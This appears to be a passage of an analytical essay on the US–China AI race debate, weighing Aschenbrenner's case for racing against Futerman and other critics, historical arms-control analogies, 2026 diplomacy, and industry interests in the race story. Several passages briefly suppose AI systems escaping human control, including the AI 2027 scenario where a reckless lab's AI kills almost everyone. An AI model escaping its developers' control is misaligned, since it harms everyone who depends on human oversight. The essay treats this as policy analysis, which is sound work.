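Futerman counted words to show which approach Aschenbrenner chose. *Situational Awareness* contains "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Futerman finds that only one of its seven uses of "existential" clearly refers to AI's risk to humanity, while three refer to an "existential race" with China. These counts are crude, since any essay about American policy will mention national security. Aschenbrenner's own account of his worst fear is better evidence. He says the scenario that most keeps him awake is China or another adversary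 stealing an automated AI researcher just before the intelligence explosion.

But Aschenbrenner also writes at length about losing control of AI and about new weapons that could kill everyone. He sees these as threats to humanity that the United States should deal with. Futerman replies that this makes little difference in practice. People who defended "the free world" in the Cold War also believed they were acting for everyone, but their actions looked much like ordinary national defence.

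It is harder to show that one essay could change what governments do. To argue that it could, Futerman points to the influence of experts as a group. Scientists helped persuade governments about the ozone layer and nuclear winter, and the AI safety community in 2024 had money and people in important posts, including Jason Matheny at RAND and Paul Christiano at the US AI Safety Institute. Futerman admits that much would depend on whether this community backed Aschenbrenner. He also mentions an Economist article about "situational awareness" that did not name Aschenbrenner.

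One part of the argument looks weak in hindsight. Futerman thought AGI might be so expensive that only a government fearing for its survival would pay for it, in which case keeping AI away from the security establishment would delay AGI. By 2026, American technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI without a state project.

### The Baruch Plan and the ozone treaty

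Critics of racing most often cite the failure to control atomic energy after the Second World War. In March 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own uranium mines and run the dangerous stages of production itself. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history, the committee relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, so its plan depended on Soviet participation.

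Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch toughened it by adding punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto. The Americans would keep their bombs until the controls were working. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that its members had to make "a choice between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts for the Carnegie Endowment. Five days later the Soviet delegate proposed banning the bombs first and introducing controls afterwards. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* describes the American offer as a "pinky promise" to disarm eventually. The negotiations continued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

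Futerman says the plan failed partly because each side put national security first. Baruch's changes support this, since they came from American worries about Soviet cheating and made the offer less attractive to the Soviets. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the debates from 1944 to 1951 and finds that radical schemes for control can win broad support, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical" (abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons*, 2023).

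The Soviet side is harder to explain by what Americans said. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build the bomb. In *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, the political scientist Matthew Rendall writes that Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control, and that Stalin seems never to have considered it. Baruch had presented the plan as a matter of life and death for the whole world, and it is hard to see how better wording could have saved it.

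Governments did cooperate to protect the ozone layer. British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and the 1987 Montreal Protocol limited the chemicals responsible. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined. But no country could use a refrigerant to disarm another, and chemical companies could sell substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer members with the cost. China joined in 1991. The two cases differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show that framing explains the different outcomes.

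Biological weapons are a closer comparison, because they involved the same two rivals and a real weapon. President Nixon gave up the American programme in 1969 because he had concluded that it added little to a nuclear arsenal, and the two governments signed a treaty in 1972. But the treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme soon after signing. The case supports both Futerman's belief that rivals can agree and Aschenbrenner's belief that they will cheat.

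Sears himself did not treat framing as the only cause. In his theory, which view of a threat prevails depends on the stability of the balance of power, the influence of various domestic groups, and leaders' beliefs about the danger. An essay could affect leaders' beliefs and perhaps help one domestic group, but it could hardly alter the balance of power. One reader told Futerman that military and economic incentives might do at least as much as rhetoric to turn AGI into a security matter. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) find existing explanations of failures over nuclear weapons and climate change unconvincing, partly because scholars have neglected unsuccessful cases.

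The theory also risks being circular. If a historian infers from governments' failure to cooperate that the national view won, the framing can't then explain that failure. A fair test would record how leaders described a threat before anyone knew the outcome. These cases suggest that rivalry explains most of the failure over atomic energy, while framing probably affected the terms that the Americans offered. This supports a modest version of Futerman's charge, in which a hostile framing could spoil an agreement that was already within reach but a friendly one could not create an agreement by itself.

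### Why Aschenbrenner calls a treaty "fanciful"

Aschenbrenner objects to an early treaty mainly because of incentives. He argues that governments will take the danger of uncontrolled AI seriously only once they understand how powerful AI is, and that by then they will also understand that military and economic dominance is at stake. The two sides would therefore start to want a safety treaty just when each had the most to gain from breaking it. He expects "breakout", a secret dash to superintelligence, to be easy, and thinks a lead of a few months could become permanent.

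In a footnote, Aschenbrenner compares a treaty on superintelligence with nuclear arms control in the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of weapons, so a country that secretly built a few hundred more would have gained little. If both had disarmed completely, the same few hundred would have given it a decisive advantage. He thinks a superintelligence treaty would be as fragile as complete disarmament. He also notes that naval limits after the First World War broke down, and that countries have struggled to keep climate agreements, which he considers a dramatically easier problem.

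Aschenbrenner's argument depends on three quantities. Let *G* be what a country would gain from a successful breakout, *L* what it would lose if the other side caught it in time, and *d* the chance of being caught in time. Keeping the treaty is the better choice when *d* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the gain is ten times the loss, inspectors must have a better than 91 per cent chance of catching a cheat. If the two are equal, anything above 50 per cent is enough. Aschenbrenner believes that *G* is enormous and *d* is low. His critics argue that *G* is smaller than he thinks, or that inspections and penalties could raise *d* and *L*.

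His alternative is for the United States to offer a deal only once it is sure to win, and he cites the history of nuclear weapons in support. He says the Americans offered peaceful nuclear technology in return for non-proliferation, and that this is the only path that has worked.

The Baruch Plan counts against that reading of history. In 1946 the United States had a monopoly on the bomb and offered to share the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology in exchange for controls. The Soviet Union chose to catch up instead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came only in 1968, when the Soviets had a large arsenal and shared the American interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner could reply that the Americans had only about ten bombs in 1946, too few to force Stalin to accept, whereas superintelligence would leave China no choice. In that case, the nuclear precedent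 gives him little support, and his strategy depends on a technological advantage that no country has ever had.

### What a lead would be worth

Futerman warned that a country might attack before it lost its nuclear deterrent, and *The Manhattan Trap* later developed this warning. Aschenbrenner largely accepts the danger, writing that the incentives for first strikes would be "tremendous" at the start. He wants to offer China a deal partly to discourage a last attempt at sabotage.

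Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a preventive war would follow. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear power's data centres over work that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see that an intelligence explosion had begun. The United States and China could also already go to war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

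War could also come through miscalculation. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capability the way they can count missiles, so both governments might enter a crisis believing they would win. A country that feared a sudden attack might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. There is a precedent for this in the Soviet Union's partly automated retaliation system, known as the "dead hand".

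Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that even if nobody attacked the leading country, it would have a decisive strategic advantage only as long as its own people controlled its AI. The intelligence explosion that is supposed to create the lead would also make losing control more likely, because fast development would leave little time for caution. They add that other dangers would remain even if AI reliably did what its makers wanted. A small group could use it to seize power, a rival could start a war, or a series of smaller disruptions could add up to a collapse. People might also gradually hand over control to AI because those who refused fell behind.

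Their argument about safety research concerns the central part of Aschenbrenner's plan. They borrow a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which compares the most capable AI a developer can handle safely with the most capable AI it has built. Development becomes unsafe when the second exceeds the first. Tests can warn the developer that this is about to happen, but the warning is useless if competition keeps the developer from stopping. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have only half as long to work with each generation of AI before a more dangerous one replaces it.

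Aschenbrenner could accept all of this about a close race, since it is why he wants a two-year lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that such a lead is achievable. A small lead may not give a country a decisive advantage, and keeping a large one requires protecting its models from theft. They cite a five-level security scale on which only the highest level can stop the most capable state spies. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three.

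They then revise the prisoner's dilemma they had used to describe the case for racing. The danger of a race lowers the value of both countries racing from 2 to 1, and doubts about a decisive advantage lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3. The benefits of working together raise the value of joint restraint from 3 to 5. These changes turn the game into a trust dilemma. They say that only the order of the numbers matters, but taken literally, the final numbers make holding back the better choice if the chance that the rival races is below two thirds. The rise from 3 to 5 is the weakest step, because it depends on forms of cooperation that the two governments would first have to achieve.

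Conrad K., who writes as a student of international relations, objects that technology decides fewer wars than Aschenbrenner's Gulf War example suggests. The United States had every technological advantage in Afghanistan and still left after spending $2.3 trillion. In most wars, a government commits only part of its strength and gives up when its losses exceed what the goal is worth. This is a reasonable warning about ordinary conflicts, but it doesn't answer Aschenbrenner's worry about a war or an ultimatum in which everything is at stake, and Conrad K. accepts that technology would be critical in a total war. A more relevant point is that other countries tend to band together against a dominant power, so an American lead could produce the hostile alliance it was meant to defeat.

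### Whether a leader would slow down

Aschenbrenner's plan requires the United States to slow down once it is safely ahead. Futerman doubts that it would. To get the lead, the government would have to convince officials, soldiers and voters that national survival depended on winning, and then persuade the same people that a six-month delay was safe. He points to the Manhattan Project, which the Americans began because they feared a German bomb and continued after learning that Germany didn't have one. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left the project for that reason.

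Rendall and colleagues raise the simpler problem that the government might not want to use its lead to work on safety. They note that the Trump administration had declared its aim of "global AI dominance" but shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people wanted.

No country has yet had to make this choice, but the American company Anthropic has made a small version of it. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower development while still arguing that the United States should stay ahead of China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November, announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

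Amodei's example shows that someone who wants to beat China can also want to slow down, which Futerman's argument would not lead one to expect. It also shows that a delay may achieve little when one company acts alone. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. And if staying ahead of China remains a condition, the pause can last only as long as the lead does. Aschenbrenner would call that a wise use of the lead, but it gives China no reason to slow down too.

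### Verification and the critics' own proposals

The critics agree that a treaty would need more than trust. Futerman thinks it would be easier to negotiate than the Baruch Plan, because nobody has superintelligence yet. Under the 1946 plan, the Soviets would have had to accept an American monopoly for an indefinite period. Today neither country would have to give up a weapon it already owned, and neither could be certain of winning a race. If each could monitor the other well enough, the threat of an attack on a secret project would help deter both from cheating.

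This is a good reason to begin before either side is clearly ahead, which is the opposite of Aschenbrenner's advice. But Futerman's answer to people who think there is no time is weak. He notes that the Americans drew up and negotiated the Baruch Plan in about a year. This shows that a government can make an offer quickly, but the negotiations produced no agreement, so it isn't evidence of how quickly a rival would accept one. He admits some sympathy for the objection if Aschenbrenner's timelines are right.

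Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want both verification, to make cheating easier to detect, and enforcement, to punish it. They admit that few people have made concrete proposals for enforcement, and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point. Sanctions would probably not deter a government that expected to dominate the world before the sanctions took effect. They also decline to assess how likely the necessary cooperation is, which leaves a large gap in an argument that cooperation is better than racing.

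In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher alternative, in which each power would threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence, first covertly and, as a last resort, with missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided about this. They think it could buy time, but if defences against hackers improved, only the missiles would be left, and a government might fire them at the wrong data centre because of bad intelligence. The threat would also weaken over time as better algorithms reduced the need for large data centres.

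Rendall and colleagues are doubtful about limits on capability because of the same progress in algorithms. They expect that people will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which no inspector could track. They put more hope in joint safety research, and in publishing its results even if the other side gives nothing back. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviets about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have been a disaster for Americans too. As a first step, Rendall and colleagues would bring Chinese experts into existing international forums.

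Their proposal needs the least trust, but it also does the least to stop a race. Nobody yet has a reliable method to share for aligning superintelligence. Shared safety research could also speed up development of the systems it was meant to make safe, because techniques that make AI follow instructions better also make it more useful, as the training methods behind ChatGPT did. *Plan A*, which proposes joint control of chip supplies, covers verification in more detail than any of these critics do.

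Conrad K. would change what governments treat as a security matter instead of trying to keep AI out of security altogether. Emergency measures would apply to particular dangers, such as the open release of highly capable models and the use of AI in weapons, and ordinary policy would apply to the rest. Conrad K. compares this to the line between strategic and tactical nuclear weapons, which supposedly allowed strict regulation of tactical ones. In fact, the main American–Soviet treaties limited strategic weapons, and no treaty has limited tactical ones. A line would also be harder to draw in AI, because the same model can be used to write software and to plan a cyberattack.

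Treating AI as a threat to all humanity has dangers of its own. Hobson and Corry (2023) respond to Sears's proposal for a security policy centred on humankind by asking, in the subtitle of *Existential security*, whether it would mean "safeguarding humanity or globalising power". A government that believed it was saving humanity could justify bombing another country's data centres as easily as one that believed it was saving itself. Futerman says this kind of securitisation needs much more discussion, though he thinks it is safer than the national kind.

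### What the two governments have done

China took part in the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and signed its declaration. In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks on AI. That same month, ten countries and the European Union agreed in Seoul to connect their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. China was not among them, and the network that grew out of the agreement also left out Chinese bodies.

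This exclusion is a real loss, since the institutes do the kind of technical work that rivals could most easily share. But Aschenbrenner's essay can't have caused it, because governments made the Seoul agreement in May 2024 and he published the essay in June. The exclusion is better evidence for what defenders of the texts say, that American officials already distrusted China.

Cooperation also continued after the essay was published. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But in the same month another part of the American government, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, called for a Manhattan Project for AGI.

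The clearest case of harm to cooperation came in 2025. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, says that the US AI Action Plan, released that July, weakened advocates of safeguards in China. Someone in Beijing who argues for caution has to explain why China should hold back when the US government has just announced that it intends to win. Three days after the plan came out, China's premier proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI, so the Chinese government had not given up on international rules, but it now had an opportunity to present itself as the responsible power.

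Sacks's account supports the critics' claim that talk of winning makes restraint harder for the other side, but it is weaker evidence that the forecasting texts were responsible. Administration officials spoke of a race, but they mostly meant one for market share, and they dismissed talk of imminent AGI. They are therefore unlikely to have drawn their plan from an essay that urged the government to prepare for AGI by about 2027.

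The two governments returned to the subject in 2026. Rendall and colleagues quote a statement President Trump made that September: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" That month, after a summit with Xi, the US announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that none of the written statements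 included this.

Critics of the race narrative can cite these talks as proof that Aschenbrenner gave up on diplomacy too early. The two countries began to discuss shared rules in 2026, while they were still competing and before either had an unbeatable lead. They might have got further by then without the previous two years of talk about winning.

Aschenbrenner's defenders can reply that he expected rapid progress to make both governments pay attention, and that they started talking about superintelligence after AI had become far more powerful. He said that a treaty wouldn't hold, not that the governments wouldn't talk, and by early December 2026 they had no treaty that could test his claim. A hotline doesn't require either country to give up any of its lead. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions restricts how armies use AI, but not how quickly companies develop it.

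An agreement that limited the training of new models and put inspectors in both countries would be much better evidence against him, especially if China and the United States signed it when they were only a few months apart in AI development. If China accepted limits only after falling far behind, or if years of meetings produced only general promises, his pessimism about an early treaty would look justified. It would still be hard to tell how much of the failure came from the incentives he described and how much from Americans believing him.

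## Whether the race story served the AI industry

Some of the people who told Americans that they were in a race with China stood to gain from that story. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites' Impunity* (2026), which takes Aschenbrenner's essay as its starting point, calls the story a "convenient shield" for an industry that wants to avoid limits on its power. Critics who point to these financial interests may mean that the forecasters wrote for gain, that companies used the story to get policies they wanted, or that the story helps the industry whatever anyone intended.

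### What each charge would need

A critic who wants to show that the forecasters wrote for gain needs evidence about what they believed. Damning evidence would show that one of them told investors something different from what he told readers, or changed his mind about China just as his investments changed.

The charge against the companies is easier to prove, because it only requires showing that they mentioned China while asking for something that would earn or save them money. It can be true even if they believed everything they said. The claim that the story helps the industry regardless of motive is about effects, so it requires the hardest comparison, between what governments did and what they would have done if nobody had mentioned China.

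None of this evidence could show that the race story is false. A drug company profits from saying its vaccine works, but the vaccine may still work. A financial interest only makes the speaker's claim less informative. Suppose officials think it equally likely that China is or isn't racing to AGI, and the head of an AI company tells them it is. If he would say so 90 per cent of the time when it was true and 80 per cent of the time when it was false, the officials should raise their estimate from 50 per cent to only about 53. If someone with nothing to gain would say so 90 per cent of the time when it was true and 20 per cent when it was false, they should raise it to about 82. Officials who hear about the race from companies therefore need other evidence, such as the China specialists' work on what Beijing was doing.

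### Who invoked China, and for what

In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim published *When the Chips Are Down*, a paper on technology companies as power brokers in the "AI race". According to Liu's account in Transformer, the paper follows the race story from 2017 onwards through advertisements, industry papers and congressional testimony, and compares what companies said about China with what they were asking for. It also traces the money and people that moved between companies, foundations and government.

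They find that the industry used China to argue for a wide range of policies, some of which contradict each other.

| Company or group | What it wanted, citing China |
|---|---|
| Scale AI, Palantir | More military spending on AI |
| Andreessen Horowitz | No safety-testing law in California |
| American Edge Project, funded by Meta | No patchwork of state AI laws |
| OpenAI | Faster data centre construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules |
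| Anthropic | Tighter controls on chip exports |
| Nvidia | Looser controls on chip exports |

Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models, made the case for a race most directly. The day after attending President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". He had earlier told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. Later totals that include private investment strongly suggest that the United States was spending more, though figures for government spending alone might not. Scale also had a $249 million deal with the Defense Department, but the testimony can't have produced it because Scale won the deal in 2022, before Wang testified.

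In California, opponents of regulation used the race story against SB 1047, a 2024 state bill that would have made developers test their most powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, paid for a website that urged Californians to write to their assembly members because the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". To support that claim, the firm would have needed to estimate how long the tests would take and how large the American lead was. The legislature passed the bill anyway. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting mainly that it singled out the largest models whether or not people used them in risky settings. The website may have contributed to the veto, but Newsom did not emphasise its argument about China.

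According to Transformer, OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House, sent while the government was preparing its AI Action Plan, mentions China more than 30 times and in every policy proposal. Some of these links are reasonable. If computing power matters for national strength, so does the speed at which a country can build data centres. The case for loosening copyright looks more like a company's own problem presented as a national one, since newspapers and authors were already suing OpenAI for training on their work and it would have wanted protection even if China had no AI industry. The Action Plan supported faster construction and more government use of AI but did not mention copyright. OpenAI got some of what it asked for, though the administration might well have chosen those policies anyway.

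The industry has also put money into elections. In August 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. By the spring of 2026 it had raised more than $100 million to support "pro-AI" candidates and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta launched two super PACs, one for policy in California and one for candidates in other states. Liu doesn't quote either Meta super PAC on China, but the chief executive of Meta's American Edge Project has said that uncoordinated state laws would give China a chance "to surge ahead".

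American Edge has used the same argument against antitrust law, where AGI hardly matters. *Silicon Valley's Human Shields*, an essay on the group's advertising, finds that its antitrust ads constantly cite the threat from China, and reproduces one captioned "China will get stronger and America will get weaker." Antitrust cases concern things like app stores and the purchase of competitors. A company that cites China against both antitrust suits and AI safety tests is probably using whatever argument works in Washington.

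### Whether the argument worked

Appeals to competition with China have a mixed record in Washington. Samm Sacks, the China specialist, told Liu it was "an open secret" there that attaching the word China to anything would get it done. But in May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which was close to the industry's ideal law, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to one despite supporters' warnings that the United States would otherwise lose to China.

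Politicians also did not need companies to teach them to talk this way. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings in 2023 and 2024, identifies several beliefs that recurred in them. One was "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are doing necessary work by building technology that promotes the country's values. One speaker warned against adopting "the Chinese model approach" to regulation and said new laws should not hurt small companies. The study finds the concern for small companies odd in an industry whose largest firms buy start-ups or hire away their founders. But the fact that politicians shared these beliefs does not mean companies deceived them. Companies seem to have found an audience that already feared China and offered it policies that fit that fear.

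The companies' influence is therefore real but hard to measure. *When the Chips Are Down* uses a historical method, which can show that a firm cited China when asking for something, and sometimes that it got what it wanted. The method can't show whether the request would have fared differently if the firm hadn't cited China. A systematic study might compare bills that opponents attacked using the China argument with similar bills where they didn't use it. Even that would be imperfect, because lobbyists would save their best arguments for the bills that worried them most.

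### Abiri's "Regulation Sacrifice"

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, asks whether deregulation would help a country win the race and how winning that way would affect its security. He doesn't dispute that countries are competing. He opposes what he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, the policy of giving up safety rules in the belief that moving faster will always protect a country better than the rules would.

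He argues that the policy makes sense only if three assumptions hold: deregulation produces a lasting lead, rules slow innovation enough to matter, and the extra speed makes the country safer even after counting the dangers that the missing rules would have prevented.

Abiri argues against a lasting lead by citing figures from Stanford's AI Index, in which the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. This is good evidence against a company's promise of permanent market dominance, but weaker evidence against Aschenbrenner's argument. The figures come from a website where users pick the better of two chatbots' answers, and two models can seem almost equally good in conversation even when one is much better at AI research. A short lead could also be enough if AI research suddenly accelerated.

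On innovation, he argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty about their liability. He says environmental standards led to Tesla and its Chinese rival BYD rather than destroying the car industry. The comparison is only partly helpful, because emissions rules created demand for a new kind of car, whereas a safety test for a frontier model creates demand only for testing. But economists have generally found that environmental rules do little harm to competitiveness, so it is fair to ask anyone who says AI rules would be ruinous for evidence.

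His argument about security is the most important, because it challenges the national security case on its own terms. Following Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony, he groups the dangers by when they would arrive. In the near term, he expects cyberattacks and mass-produced misinformation, which rules on disclosure and liability could reduce. Later, AI could help small groups make biological weapons unless laws require checks on models and on DNA orders. If AGI comes, competing countries would be tempted to deploy systems they can't control. A country that removes its own safeguards also makes it easier for its enemies to use its technology, since models leak and spread. When several countries reason the same way, all of them end up less safe, which is the point of his title.

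Abiri thinks the Regulation Sacrifice survives because it suits companies that dislike oversight, politicians who like simple stories, and a public ready to see competition everywhere. He shows that these groups benefit, but not that this is why the idea survives. Officials could also hold it because they overrate speed. His case against the policy is stronger because it doesn't depend on this explanation and would be just as good if every executive were sincere.

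His work also complicates the charge against the forecasters, because he cites *AI 2027* in a footnote to support his own argument. He uses it to illustrate how stolen models can cancel a safety advantage and how a faster race leaves less time for arms control. Aschenbrenner doesn't fit the Regulation Sacrifice well either. He wanted the government deeply involved in AI development, with mandatory security rules for companies, and he valued a lead because it would leave room for caution.

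### Funders and appointees

People who spread the race story sometimes have the same funder as its critics. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) has funded Transformer, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. Liu discloses these ties in her article and adds that the foundation funded RAND and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. The foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million, and the foundation's former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025.

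Liu criticised the thinking behind the Biden administration's chip controls, even though people from these organisations helped to design them. This suggests that funding didn't determine what she wrote, which is a small reason to trust her account. Still, her harshest criticism is of companies without ties to the foundation.

Under Trump, other ties mattered more. Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been a manager at Scale AI. Peter Thiel, who co-founded Palantir, gave $15 million to support JD Vance's Senate campaign in 2022. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Sam Altman personally. These connections explain how companies got the administration's attention. They explain less well why the administration talked of a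 race, since former investors would probably favour light regulation whether or not China was competing.

### Aschenbrenner's fund

Aschenbrenner has the clearest financial interest of the forecasters. His essay called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy, and his hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, invested in companies that would profit from one. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025) reported that the fund managed $1.5 billion by October 2025. *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (Goldman, 2026) reported in spring 2026 that the fund was also buying shares in Bitcoin miners, whose sites have the electricity supply that AI data centres need.

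The fund then grew enormously and nearly collapsed. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* puts its peak at $45 billion in assets and its reported return for the first half of 2026 at 439 per cent. Much of this came from borrowed money. When AI shares fell in July, the banks demanded more collateral and the fund had to sell most of its public holdings to Citadel, a larger investment firm. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reports that, despite losing 65 per cent in the third quarter, the fund was still up 88.5 per cent for the year through September. At these returns, $100 invested in January would have grown to $539 by the end of June and fallen to about $189 by the end of September.

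Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reports that the fund managed more than $10 billion by 19 November, down from more than $20 billion before the crisis. The Decoder's figure of $45 billion may be higher because it includes assets bought with loans. An estimated $5 billion of what remained was a stake in Anthropic. Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that democracies must stay ahead in AI, therefore now has up to half his fund in an American AI company whose chief executive argues the same.

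This proves that he had a financial interest in the forecast, but not that the interest was his motive. He would have had reason to buy exactly these shares whether he sincerely expected AGI by 2027 or had invented the forecast to sell a fund. His statements to investors are slightly more informative. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026) reports that he predicted "full-on superintelligence" in 2028 in a letter dated 24 November 2026. He was giving his clients much the same forecast as his readers, but this is only modest evidence that he means it, because a letter to investors is also a kind of advertisement. The loans are better evidence, because he would have been foolish to stake the fund's survival on the forecast if he thought it was merely good marketing, though the money at risk belonged largely to other people.

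The fund gains when companies spend more on AI, which they could do for ordinary commercial reasons without any contest with China. The race matters to his returns mainly because it makes governments less likely to slow the industry. A treaty that limited the training of new models would probably hurt a fund with so much in Anthropic. The essay's dismissal of an early treaty as "fanciful" therefore fits his present interests, but he published it before the fund had built up these positions, and the soundness of his reasons depends on whether either side could cheat.

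### Kokotajlo, and Gyges's objection

Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI suggests that he was not trying to serve the industry. When he left in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though refusing could mean losing shares he had already earned. The New York Times valued his shares at about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. After Vox exposed the policy that May, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, so he seems not to have lost his. That summer he helped organise an open letter asking AI companies to let employees warn the public about risks, and he publicly criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 1047.

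Daniel Kokotajlo put most of his savings at risk so that he could criticise OpenAI, which makes it unlikely that he wrote *AI 2027* to promote the company. Taking that risk doesn't make him a good forecaster. And if he still held OpenAI shares when he published *AI 2027*, he stood to gain from anything that raised investors' expectations of the company.

The blogger S.E. Gyges objected that the assumptions in *AI 2027* suit OpenAI, and several of them do. In the scenario, more computing power and better training lead to superintelligence within a few years, and a company that spends far more than it earns needs investors to believe this. One American laboratory stays ahead of all the others, and its fictional name, OpenBrain, resembles OpenAI's. In the slowdown ending, the President shuts down its competitors' projects and sells it most of their computing power. A reader who took the scenario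 as advice could conclude that the safest policy was to pick a national champion, and that OpenAI would be a natural choice.

The reply is that the scenario makes the leading company look dangerous, since OpenBrain hides its progress from the public and, in one ending, its recklessness gets almost everyone killed. Kokotajlo and his co-authors also wrote that OpenBrain stood for whichever company was leading, to avoid singling one out. Their later proposals would hurt a leading company badly. *Plan A* would make it publish its research, and the group's other proposals would slow it down by law. A company might welcome a reputation for building something powerful enough to end the world, since power attracts investors, but it would hardly want the regulation that Kokotajlo recommends because of that power.

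Gyges's objection is more useful for identifying which assumptions need checking. Max Harms, who also fears superintelligence and has no reason to flatter OpenAI, doubted too that one company could keep such a lead. The assumption about speed has held up better. In the authors' own checks, progress was slower than predicted in 2025 but ahead of the scenario by November 2026. That later result also happens to suit the industry, and anyone disputing it would need to examine how progress was measured.

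### Whether the industry needed short timelines

The sharpest disagreement among the companies is over selling chips to China. Amodei has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first, and wants tighter export controls. Babic and Wong (2026), who think "AI race" is a misnomer, accuse him of promoting safety at home while encouraging talk of an arms race abroad. Nvidia also describes a contest with China, but argues that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". According to Phenomenal World (2025), the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally lobbied Trump to allow sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier restrictions. He argued that the United States was better off if China depended on American designs. In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed exports of the more powerful H200,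 with a 25 per cent fee on each sale.

Each company's position suits its business. Nvidia sells chips and China is a huge market, while Anthropic buys chips and benefits when export controls weaken some of its competitors. But in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies under Chinese control, which it says cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. This suggests that Amodei believes what he says, and so does his having argued for controls in much the same terms since before his company was rich.

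Anthropic and Nvidia also mean different things by winning. Controls that delay China by a year or two are very valuable if AGI will arrive in that time and decide who dominates. If AI will spread slowly through the economy over decades, the delay matters less, and it may be better to keep Chinese developers on American chips. Short timelines therefore support Anthropic's policy over Nvidia's, because they give a reason to deny China chips now that general rivalry alone does not.

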